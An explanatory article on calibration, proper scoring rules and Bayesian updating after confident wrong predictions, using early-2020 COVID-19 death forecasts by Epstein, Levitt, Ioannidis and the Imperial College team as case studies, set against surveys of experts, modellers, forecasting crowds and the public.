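# How to update after a confident wrong prediction, with early COVID-19 forecasts as the case

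## What a confident wrong prediction is, and who has to update on it

A forecast is a claim about something nobody yet knows, and it is confident when the forecaster considers every other outcome unlikely. When a confident forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster has to decide what, if anything, to change about how they forecast, and the people who listened have to decide how far to trust that forecaster next time. In the nineteenth century, meteorologists were already arguing about how to grade forecasts. Psychologists, economists and political scientists later applied similar checks to quiz answers and to predictions about stock markets and wars.

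The COVID-19 pandemic is the main case. Between January and August 2020, several eminent people speaking outside their own fields predicted with great confidence how bad it would be, and were wrong by factors of ten to a thousand. The older cases are public warnings of catastrophes that did not come. Two that people still cite are Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and acid rain, the damage that air pollution does to lakes and forests when it falls in rain and snow. Such a warning may have been mistaken, or it may have prompted the action that removed the danger.

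### Probabilities and calibration

Confidence is hard to check when a forecaster expresses it only in words. In the 1960s, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to put numbers on phrases in intelligence reports. "Probable" could mean 30% to one person and 80% to another, as the forecaster Molly Hickman recounts in *How Not To Predict The Future*. Journalists have the same trouble. Chivers (2020), a science writer, admitted that his own January headline, which said the new coronavirus would not be the next Black Death, had committed him to almost nothing.

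A probability forecast is more exact. It names an event, a deadline, and the probability that the event will happen by then. Someone who puts 90% on "no pandemic" has also put 10% on a pandemic, which, as Chivers points out, is a large chance of something terrible. If the pandemic then comes, the forecaster has missed but had allowed for that outcome.

A single miss at 90% proves nothing by itself. We can judge the 90% by its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 90% of the things a forecaster gives 90% should happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten unrelated forecasts at 90% still has a 65% chance of at least one miss. Four or more misses would be stronger evidence of poor calibration, because such a forecaster would have that many in only about one in 80 sets of ten. Tom Liptay is a "superforecaster", a title given to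 the top 2% in the political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. After three COVID-19 questions, he seemed to be beating a panel of disease experts, but he told Chivers that three questions were mainly noise and that he would see how he stood after twenty.

The once-in-80 figure holds only if the forecasts are unrelated. Ten predictions about one epidemic may all rest on the same assumption about how fast the disease spreads. If that assumption is wrong, they fail together, and ten misses provide little more information than one. It takes very few misses to raise doubts about forecasts made with 99% confidence, because only one in a hundred should miss, and a single miss at 100% shows that the stated confidence was wrong.

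Overconfidence is the habit of stating probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than one's results justify. Researchers have found it nearly everywhere they have looked. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that people in laboratory quizzes who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 75% of the time. Professional economic forecasters do worse. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident they were right about two times in three. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, examines more than 13,300 stock market forecasts collected from company executives over ten years. Ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time contained it 36% of the time.

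The best-calibrated forecasts come from people who know they are being scored. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made about world events over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, which is close to perfect calibration. They were less well calibrated at the extremes, where events given a 95% chance happened 90% of the time and events called certain happened only 84% of the time. Much of that shortfall came from forecasts made soon after a question opened, when little information was available. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year, while extra years of taking part made no visible difference to calibration. The volunteers had regular feedback and a ranking. Public commentators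 mostly have neither, so their claims of certainty are probably no more reliable.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Moore and colleagues give the example of a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns when to carry an umbrella because the forecasts lack resolution, the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that will not.

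### Scoring a miss

A score combines calibration and resolution in one number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, which Kolassa sets out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier added the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

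The main alternative is the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it back to at least 1952 and leaves out the minus sign, so that higher is better. Both conventions are in use. Of the two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

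Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, and it happens. The forecaster had 95% on the wrong side:

Brier score = (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, or about 0.90

Log score = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3.0

Here are the same sums for other levels of confidence.

| Probability on the wrong side | Probability on what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
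| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

A miss at 99% confidence receives twice the penalty of a miss at 70% under the Brier score, and nearly four times the penalty under the log score. The two scores differ most near 100%. A forecaster who says 99% claims to be wrong only a fifth as often as one who says 95%, yet the Brier penalty for a miss is only slightly higher at 99%, while the log penalty is about half again as large. Anyone who cares about the difference between a rare disaster and a very rare one therefore has a reason to prefer the log score. Its drawback is that a single miss at 100% receives an infinite penalty, which ruins a forecaster's record permanently, however good the other forecasts are.

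Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Statisticians call such a score proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they round up to 100%, they score 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, for a worse expected score of 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system using only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself." Rounding up scores worse because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome. With the plain gap, saying 70% would score 0.42 on average and saying 100% would score 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

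### From a score to a change of mind

A score measures how bad a miss was. Bayes' rule covers what to believe afterwards, and its simplest version uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

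The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. The hypothesis is that Doe died during that year. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, so the prior probability is 0.87%, or odds of roughly 1 to 114. We then learn that Doe was 75 or older. That age group made up 57% of the people who died that year and 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. This raises the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%. A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence, but Doe still very probably survived, because the prior odds of death were so low.

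A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases, such as the 0.87% at the start of the calculation. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable when working out a base rate. For Doe, it could be all Americans or only those aged 75 or over, who have a base rate more than nine times as high. The narrower class is clearly the better guide for Doe, but with a new virus or a new warning of catastrophe, people who agree on all the arithmetic can still disagree about which past cases to include.

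The gap between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule uses to compare their views. If one forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and another gave it 30%, and it happened, the event was six times more probable on the second forecaster's view. The likelihood ratio is therefore six, and their log scores differ by its natural logarithm, about 1.8.

### The forecaster's task and the reader's

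People often confuse two tasks that follow a wrong prediction. The forecaster has to find the cause of the error in order to correct their method. A reader has to decide how much to trust the forecaster next time, which depends on the error's diagnostic value, meaning how much more often unreliable forecasters make errors like this one than reliable forecasters do. This is again a likelihood ratio, with the forecaster's reliability as the hypothesis.

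Hickman learned from a small error of her own that gave readers almost no reason to change their view of her. In September 2022 she put 72% on Xi Jinping still being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, when the average of other forecasters on the same platform was 94%. Xi stayed. Her Brier score was 0.08 and the crowd's was below 0.01, but readers could have concluded almost nothing from that, since she had been on the right side and, as she says herself, one forecast is not enough to judge anybody by. She still looked for the cause and found two faults in her method. She had listed every way Xi might leave office (death, retirement, a coup, a change of title), put a small probability on each, and combined them. It is easy to keep thinking of more ways and very hard to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, so the total came out too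 high. She had also treated the possibilities as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed. She could not have found either fault from her score, but once she knew about them she could fix them before the next question.

A forecaster who was 95% confident and wrong may review the reasoning honestly and find nothing to fix, because one in twenty forecasts at that level should turn out wrong. A reader who sees only the outcome can't rule out a bad method, so they still have some reason to trust the forecaster a little less.

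Forecasters also have their notes and some memory of their reasoning, while readers have only the published forecast and the result. But forecasters have the strongest motive to settle on a flattering cause for a miss. When a forecaster explains a miss in public, readers do better to weigh the explanation as one more piece of evidence than to assume that the forecaster has already fixed the problem.

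Readers can sometimes adjust how much weight they give a forecaster without knowing why the forecasts failed. Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had worked on China for years, finished in the top 2% of Tetlock's tournament but told Hickman that he "bombed" on the questions about China. He did much better on Africa, where he had never worked. Koehler had to find out why, and it took him what he called serious de-biasing work to catch up. Hickman's explanation is that detailed knowledge makes it harder to notice when new events undermine one's picture of a subject. A reader could see from Koehler's scores alone that his early forecasts on China deserved less weight than his career suggested. Asking the forecasters how expert they were would not have helped. Moore and colleagues had their volunteers rate their own expertise on each question, and the ratings had little to do with who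 turned out to be right.

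## Establish what was predicted: early COVID-19 forecasts

To judge how wrong a forecast was, a reader needs to know what the forecaster expected, when they said so, how sure they were, what they assumed, and the forecast's horizon (the date by which the result would be known). Most people learn of a famous wrong prediction second-hand, from a headline or an opponent's article, and these accounts often omit some of those details. They may drop a hedge, or present a figure that applied only if nobody did anything as a plain prediction.

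Conditions cause the most difficulty in judging a forecast. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some condition holds, such as no government action. If the condition never holds, the outcome cannot directly show whether the forecast was right. A scenario commits its author to even less, because it describes what would follow from certain assumptions without estimating how likely they are.

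The forecasts in the four cases below date from February to July 2020. The outcomes are official counts of reported deaths, which eventually reached 1.1 million in the United States and about 7 million worldwide, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt*. Each miss is expressed as a factor, so a forecast of 100 deaths was too low by a factor of ten if 1,000 people died.

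### Richard Epstein

Richard Epstein is a law professor at New York University and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. On 16 March 2020 he published an article arguing that American officials were overreacting to the virus. He wrote that "the current 67 deaths should translate into about 500 deaths at the end." One copy on the Hoover Institution's website (2020) instead predicts about 5,000 US deaths. The original figure survives because other outlets quoted it, including Reason in *Richard Epstein* and Law&Crime in *Law Prof's Optimistic COVID-19 Death Toll Prediction Circulated Through the White House*.

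The original wording also shows how Epstein got the number. About 6,500 people had died worldwide, and he thought the total would rise about eightfold and stay under 50,000. He then assumed that US deaths would grow by the same factor, from 67 to 536.

The US count passed 500 a week later, on 23 March. In a new column that day for the Hoover Institution (2020), Epstein wrote that his two numbers were "clearly not in sync" and that the US figure should have been 2,000 to 2,500. Reason's *Richard Epstein Cops to a 'Stupid Gaffe' in Controversial Coronavirus Essay* records that by the next day he was calling the 500 "a stupid gaffe" and saying that the correct number was 5,000. He added a correction to the article on 24 March, when the US count stood at 592, but an editing error made it look as if he had meant 50,000. In a revision that the Hoover Institution (2020) published on 6 April, he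 withdrew all the numbers but not the argument behind them. The editors did not fix the garbled correction until 21 April.

It is hard to treat the 500 as a misprint for 5,000, because the eightfold multiplication gives about 500. A corrected figure is a new forecast. A fair record therefore includes both 500 on 16 March and 5,000 on 24 March, when Epstein had seen eight more days of data.

His confidence is harder to pin down. He called it "more probable than not" that world deaths would stay under 50,000. Taken literally, that commits him to anything above 50%, and a miss at 51% has a Brier score of 0.26, hardly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everything. He also ended the article by allowing that his analysis might be "all wrong, even deeply flawed." Elsewhere he sounded much surer. In the correction he said he believed that 5,000 was "far more accurate" than the common claim that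 a million Americans could die. That comparison can be checked. The eventual toll was 220 times his figure and within about 10% of the million. (The million was partly lucky. It came from a model of a single epidemic with few precautions, while the real deaths came in several waves.)

Epstein attached no condition to his numbers. Dorf (2020), in *Richard Epstein's Laffer Curve of Death*, reads him as predicting about 500 deaths even without substantial government intervention. Epstein did expect people to protect themselves, and he noted that "voluntary and forced separation" was already extensive. Whether his forecast assumed government measures makes little difference to the verdict on it, because if those measures saved lives, more people would have died without them and the forecast would have been further off.

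He gave no date either, only "at the end", so the size of the miss depends on when one counts. His figure of 500 was too low by a factor of 1.2 on 24 March and of 19 on 6 April, when the count was 9,655. Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) pointed out that US deaths had reached 50,000 by 23 April, which was 100 times his figure and equal to his limit for the whole world. The world total had passed that limit by about 10 April, when The Georgia Straight's *Stanford University epidemiologist John Ioannidis calls out media for panicking the public* put it above 100,000. Epstein was forecasting the final toll, so the right comparison is with 1.1 million, which is 2,200 times his figure. Even if he meant only the first wave, his figure was too low by a factor of at least 100.

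### Michael Levitt

Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry for computer models of chemical systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Why this Nobel laureate predicts a quicker coronavirus recovery* (2020) describes his early success in forecasting COVID-19. On 31 January China reported 46 new deaths, up from 42 the day before. Daily deaths were still rising, but more slowly. In a report to friends on 1 February, Levitt predicted that the growth would slow further over the next week and that daily deaths would soon start to fall. Three weeks later he forecast that China would end up with about 80,000 confirmed cases and 3,250 deaths. On 16 March it had 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths.

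Both of Levitt's predicted totals were accurate to within half a percent, and they count toward his track record as much as his later predictions do. His February report was probably more impressive, because by the time he predicted the totals, he was saying that growth had already peaked, and it is much easier to predict an epidemic's final size once it is slowing down.

The newspaper published its article on 22 March because Levitt now expected something similar in the United States and elsewhere. "We're going to be fine," he said. Nobody can score that statement because it contains no number or date. He also called social-distancing mandates critical, a condition people leave out when they quote only the reassurance.

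Levitt's forecast for Israel was more definite. On 18 March the country had about 400 confirmed cases and no deaths, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Q&A with Prof. Gabi Barbash*. In a radio interview that month, quoted in United with Israel's *Nobel Laureate*, he said, "I will be surprised if the number of deaths in Israel surpasses ten." He added that, with the new restrictions, even five would surprise him. He told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu much the same thing.

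The press made Levitt's forecast firmer than it was. *Nobel laureate*, Edmunds's report for the Jerusalem Post, kept the word "surprised" in its headline, but the summary beneath it stated that Levitt predicted no more than ten Israelis would die. Someone who would be surprised by an eleventh death still thinks it possible. If "surprised" means a 5% chance, the miss has a log score of 3.0, whereas the score would be infinite if he had ruled out an eleventh death. Levitt never gave a percentage, so anyone who scores his forecast has to choose one and disclose that choice.

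*Buying Time with COVID-19 Outbreak Response, Israel* (2020) reports that Israel had 223 deaths by the end of April, about 22 times his figure of ten and 45 times his figure of five. The restrictions he mentioned were in force, so the error can't be blamed on their absence.

On 25 July Levitt made the most precise forecast of the three, tweeting that US COVID-19 "will be done in 4 weeks with a total reported death below 170,000." He would count it as over if deaths from all causes had been back at their normal level for a week, even if some COVID-19 deaths and cases were still being reported after 25 August. KFF Health News carried reports that the US toll had passed 144,000 on 23 July, with about 1,000 people dying a day. At that pace the total would have been about 177,000 on 25 August, so Levitt's forecast required the average to fall below 800 deaths a day.

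Deaths did not fall in time, and the reported total was a little under 180,000 at the deadline, about 5% above Levitt's limit. The forecast also failed his own test. He told UnHerd (2020) after the deadline that about 5,000 more Americans were dying each week than the normal 55,000.

 

After the deadline, Levitt told UnHerd (2020) that about 5,000 more Americans than the usual 55,000 were dying each week.

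The forecast of 170,000 deaths was too low by a factor of 6.5 compared with the eventual 1.1 million. Using this larger factor is fair, because an epidemic that was over in August would have added few deaths afterwards. Still, the serious mistake was saying that the epidemic was ending, and neither factor measures that well.

### John Ioannidis

John Ioannidis is a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, so he was writing about his own field. In *A fiasco in the making*, published by the medical news site STAT on 17 March, Ioannidis (2020) argued that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data on how many people had the virus.

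His best evidence on the death rate came from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship where seven of about 700 infected people had died. The passengers were mostly elderly, and after adjusting for age he put the rate for the US population at 0.125%. Seven deaths are very few to go on, so he allowed that the true rate might be five times lower or five times higher. Other uncertainties widened the range to between 0.05% and 1%, in a passage that the blog Rad Geek People's Daily reproduces. He took 0.3% as a "mid-range guess" and supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus:

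330 million people × 1% infected × 0.3% of those dying = 9,900, or about 10,000 deaths

He also described a pessimistic scenario in which 60% of the world caught the virus and 1% of those people died, for a total of more than 40 million deaths. When he later defended the essay, he presented the 10,000 and the 40 million side by side, but the first number is for the United States and the second is for the world. The pessimistic rates would mean about 2 million US deaths, 200 times the optimistic figure. Most of that gap comes from the share of people infected, which is 60 times as high in the pessimistic scenario, while the death rate is about three times as high.

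Ioannidis says the figure of 10,000 deaths was never a forecast. He calls that reading a "strawman" and says he gave two extremes to show how little anyone knew. The essay's wording gives him some support, since the calculation begins "If we assume". Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, which the magazine later corrected on several points, also describes the essay as allowing that deaths could be as low as 10,000 or could approach the level of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

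Jonathan Howard, a neurologist and psychiatrist, argues the opposite in Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths*. Ioannidis said of his pessimistic scenario "which I do not espouse", but put no such disclaimer on the optimistic one. The optimistic scenario also used a "mid-range guess", which is odd if it was meant as an extreme. Ioannidis also wrote that 10,000 deaths would go unnoticed among ordinary flu deaths and get less coverage than a dull basketball game. In a paper two days later, he called the claim that 20% to 60% of adults would be infected "substantially exaggerated".

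Howard is persuasive about what Ioannidis thought more likely, but the calculation still isn't a forecast that anyone can score, because Ioannidis never said how probable it was that only 1% of Americans would be infected. Critics who report that he missed by a factor of 110 have supplied that probability themselves. His defenders, though, have to ignore the disclaimer to say that he treated both ends alike.

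Three weeks later, on 9 April, Ioannidis made a clearer forecast of "fewer than 40,000 deaths this season" in the US, which he called an informed estimate from limited testing data. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), thought this caveat was reasonable but counted the number as an erroneous prediction. The US toll was about 18,000 the day after the forecast and 50,000 two weeks after that. Ioannidis did not say when the season ended, but by 23 July the toll was 3.6 times his limit.

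### Imperial College

On the day Epstein's article appeared, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published a simulation with very different results, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They calculated that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 2.2 million people in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain.

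The forecast was for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". It therefore assumed that the government would not act and that nobody would stay at home out of fear. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and from this they calculated that 81% of the population would catch the virus. They put the death rate among infected people in Britain at 0.9%, with a range from 0.4% to 1.4%. They did not count the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of room.

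They then ran the simulation with various measures in place. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart for a few months would roughly halve the deaths, to 1.1–1.2 million in the United States. Much tougher measures, repeated whenever intensive-care cases rose, would cut British deaths to between 5,600 and 120,000 over two years. The think tank AIER said "it depends" how many deaths the team had predicted.

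The projection of 2.2 million deaths in the United States assumed no control measures and no change in people's behaviour. Neither assumption held, but critics often treat the figure as a failed prediction. The same confusion arose in Britain in late March, when Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told Parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 under the policies the government had adopted. Some commentators took this as a retreat from 500,000. Ferguson replied that the larger figure had not changed and still assumed no mitigation, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, noted that his estimate of how fast the virus spread had gone up.

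Critics should look instead at the forecast of 20,000 deaths, because its condition was met and it can be checked against the outcome. It was too low, as Britain's reported deaths passed 20,000 before the end of April.

Gelman describes another misreading. John Fund, a political columnist, pointed out that the real tolls of earlier outbreaks were lower every time than the upper bounds of Ferguson's forecasts. An upper bound should usually be higher than the real toll. Fund would have had a stronger complaint if the tolls had often fallen outside the forecast ranges.

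A reader commenting on Gelman's post compared critics of the early models to a driver who wears a seatbelt on a doctor's advice, doesn't crash, and decides that the advice was worthless. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that a conditional forecast can't fail if its condition is never met. In that case, the forecast shouldn't get credit either.

The team also forecast what would happen once measures were relaxed, which provides some indirect evidence. They expected infections to rebound, potentially to the scale of an uncontrolled epidemic. Many places did relax their measures, and NBER's *COVID's Lessons for Future Modeling of Pandemics* reports that later waves were much smaller than standard epidemiological models had predicted. That counts against models of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about the 2.2 million figure, since people could still change their behaviour during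 the later waves.

The final US toll of 1.1 million also does not vindicate the team's figure for milder measures, although the numbers match. The team calculated that figure for one epidemic with a few months of restrictions and no vaccine, and those conditions did not hold.

### Which claims can be scored

In the table, a claim is scorable if its condition held and the outcome could have shown it to be wrong. If the forecaster used only words, the reader still has to translate them into a number to calculate a probability score.

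| Claim | Date (2020) | Stated confidence | Condition | Outcome | Size of miss | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein: about 500 US deaths | 16 March | "should" | None | 1.1 million | 2,200 | Yes |
| Epstein: about 5,000 US deaths | 24 March | "could prove somewhat optimistic" | None | 1.1 million | 220 | Yes |
| Epstein: under 50,000 deaths worldwide | 16 March | "more probable than not" | None | About 7 million | 140 | Yes |
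| Levitt: about 3,250 deaths in China | Late February | None given | None | 3,245 by 16 March | 1.0 | Yes |
| Levitt: no more than ten deaths in Israel | March | Would be "surprised" by more | None; five with restrictions | 223 by end of April | 22 (45 for five) | Yes |
| Levitt: US epidemic over by 25 August | 25 July | "will" | None | Weekly deaths still about 5,000 above normal | No factor applies | Yes |
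| Levitt: under 170,000 US deaths | 25 July | "will" | None | Just under 180,000 at the deadline; 1.1 million eventually | 1.05; 6.5 | Yes |
| Ioannidis: about 10,000 US deaths | 17 March | Disputed | 1% infected, 0.3% of them die | 1.1 million | 110 if read as a forecast | No |
| Ioannidis: under 40,000 US deaths "this season" | 9 April | "informed estimate" | None | 144,000 by 23 July | 3.6 | Yes, once "season" has an end date |
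| Imperial: 2.2 million US deaths | 16 March | Range given for the death rate only | No measures and no change in behaviour | Condition never held | None | No |
| Imperial: 1.1–1.2 million US deaths | 16 March | Range given for the death rate only | A few months of milder measures | Condition never held | None | No |
| Ferguson: under 20,000 UK deaths | Late March | "unlikely" to be more | Policies then in force | Passed before end of April | Above 1 | Yes |

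## Compare the miss with what others predicted at the time

A forecast that was too low by a factor of ten may reflect poor judgement or a question so hard that almost everybody got it wrong. To tell which, a reader has to know how others answered the same question at the same time.

Suppose 90% of unreliable forecasters got a question wrong. If 80% of reliable forecasters also got it wrong, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the miss gives a reader almost no reason to think less of any one forecaster. If only 10% of reliable forecasters got it wrong, the ratio is nine. A miss shared by a whole profession can still lower a reader's trust in that profession, but it is no reason to single out one member.

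Forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same quantity and deadline and date from nearly the same time. The US death count rose from 67 to 592 between 16 and 24 March 2020, so someone forecasting on the later date had a large advantage.

### British experts and the public

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited the experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, through social media. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, giving for each a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

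The table gives the median best estimates. The middle column covers the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test.

| Question | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | All of the public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
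| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

If people were perfectly calibrated, three of each person's four ranges would contain the true answer on average. The experts averaged 1.8, the most numerate quarter of the public 0.7, and the public as a whole 0.5. For UK deaths, 36% of the experts and 10% of the public gave a range that contained the outcome.

The public expected about one twenty-fifth as many infections as there were, and a death rate more than three times too high. The experts were within a factor of 1.6 on infections and 1.3 on the British death rate. The public's two errors partly cancelled out in their forecast of deaths, so comparing only the death forecasts makes the experts' lead look modest and understates how much more the experts knew.

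Only one of the survey's four outcomes, the number of deaths, came from a direct count, and the researchers had to estimate the other three. The four questions were closely related, so a person who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about others. The survey also asked for a best estimate first, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow. These problems affected both groups, though, so they are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* quotes Recchia as saying that many of the people approached for comments or predictions have "relevant expertise, but not necessarily the most relevant". We may therefore learn little from the results about the specialists who were advising the government.

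Neil Ferguson's forecast looks more ordinary beside these answers. In late March he predicted fewer than 20,000 British deaths, and the toll by the end of the year was at least 3.8 times that. The typical expert, with about two more weeks of data, was too low by a factor of 2.5. Ferguson did somewhat worse than his peers, since he had offered 20,000 as a likely ceiling, but he erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

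### American disease modellers

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) provides the best comparison for the American forecasts. From February to May 2020, McAndrew and Reich ran 13 weekly surveys of researchers who model infectious diseases. Forty-one people took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich combined the answers in a linear pool, which averages everyone's probabilities. If one expert gives a 20% chance to more than 100,000 deaths and another gives 60%, their pooled probability is 40%.

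In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May 2020, modellers estimated how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median of their pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, and they considered a toll of about a million plausible. The count at the end of December was 336,802, about 1.3 to 2.2 times the medians but within the pooled forecast's range in all five surveys.

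Those ranges were very wide, and on 16 March the lower end was only 6,000 deaths. The pool was still informative because it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 when fewer than 100 Americans had died.

Richard Epstein published his forecast of 500 American deaths that same day. That was one twelfth of the pool's lower limit, and his correction to 5,000 eight days later was still below it. By the end of the year, the death toll was about 670 times his original forecast but at most 3.4 times the pool's 16 March median, which was above 100,000. The question was hard, but people who studied epidemics for a living had come within a small factor of the answer, and McAndrew and Reich were publishing the results every week.

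Epstein's forecast looks less bad next to the general public's. Recchia and colleagues cite a survey from mid-March in which Germans forecast their country's deaths by the end of the year. Germany's deaths passed the median answer 16 days later, while US deaths took a week to pass Epstein's forecast of 500. His miss suggests that he forecast as a layman would, which readers might not have expected from a confident article by a senior academic.

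John Ioannidis's figure of 10,000, if it was a forecast at all, was near the bottom of the modellers' range. His later forecast of fewer than 40,000 deaths "this season" was too low, but so was the forecast from a computer model that the federal government used. According to McAndrew and Reich, that model predicted in late March that the outbreak would kill 81,000 people and end by early August. By 23 July the toll had reached 144,000, about 63,000 more than the model had predicted and more than 104,000 above Ioannidis's forecast.

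Michael Levitt's limit of 170,000 American deaths wasn't an outlier either. In early May the modellers' median forecast for the end of the year was 256,000 deaths, with an 80% chance of between 118,000 and 1.2 million. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 197,000 and a range of 120,000 to 460,000. Levitt's number is within both ranges. The surveys include no forecasts comparable to his claim in late July that the epidemic would be over in four weeks, or to his forecast for Israel.

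The modellers did much worse over short periods. In mid-March, 18 of them forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their average was about 20,000 and the outcome was 122,653, according to *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts*, a post on an online forum. Only three gave an 80% range that contained the outcome. The post at first treated this as a failed test of calibration, because about 14 of the ranges should have contained it. Its author withdrew the point after a reader objected. All 18 were answering the same question, so one surprise could make nearly all of them wrong. Metaculus users seem to have done about as badly, partly because New York expanded its testing so quickly.

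In the first four weekly surveys, the pool's median forecast of the coming week's cases was 51% too low on average. The bias almost disappeared in the later surveys, after the modellers started receiving weekly feedback. The pool's 90% ranges contained the outcome in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest the ranges may have been too wide, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time.

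The pool could succeed where most of its members failed because averaging forecasts from people who disagree produces a wider range than most of them would give alone. When McAndrew and Reich ranked the pool with the individual forecasts, it was in the more accurate half on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts who had done well in earlier weeks did not significantly improve the pool's accuracy. A journalist who calls one epidemiologist will probably get a narrower and less reliable answer than a pool of epidemiologists could give.

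### Forecasting crowds and social scientists

Accounts of how well the forecasting sites did in early 2020 differ widely. On 28 January, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters to predict what the World Health Organization's total case count would be on 20 March (*How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020). The count had been 2,798 the day before. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, the highest of which was "More than 200,000". That range was correct, as the count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

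In early February 2020, superforecasters predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 COVID-19 cases. That range was too low, because the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. Law (2020) still treats the forecast as a success in the Time article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), reports that on 20 February the superforecasters gave only a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases. Scored as a yes-or-no question, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 and a log score of 3.5.

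The superforecasters were close to the right number, far closer than Epstein was with deaths, but they were much too sure that it would not be higher. Good Judgment Open's page for the question lists a final crowd forecast of 100% for the correct range, but this doesn't help us judge February's forecasts because the answer was already known when the question closed.

Comparisons between Metaculus and the disease modellers use very few questions. *A quick and crude comparison* first put the modellers ahead, then put Metaculus ahead in an update after more results came in. Metaculus's own comparison used eight questions. With so few, one or two surprises can reverse the ranking.

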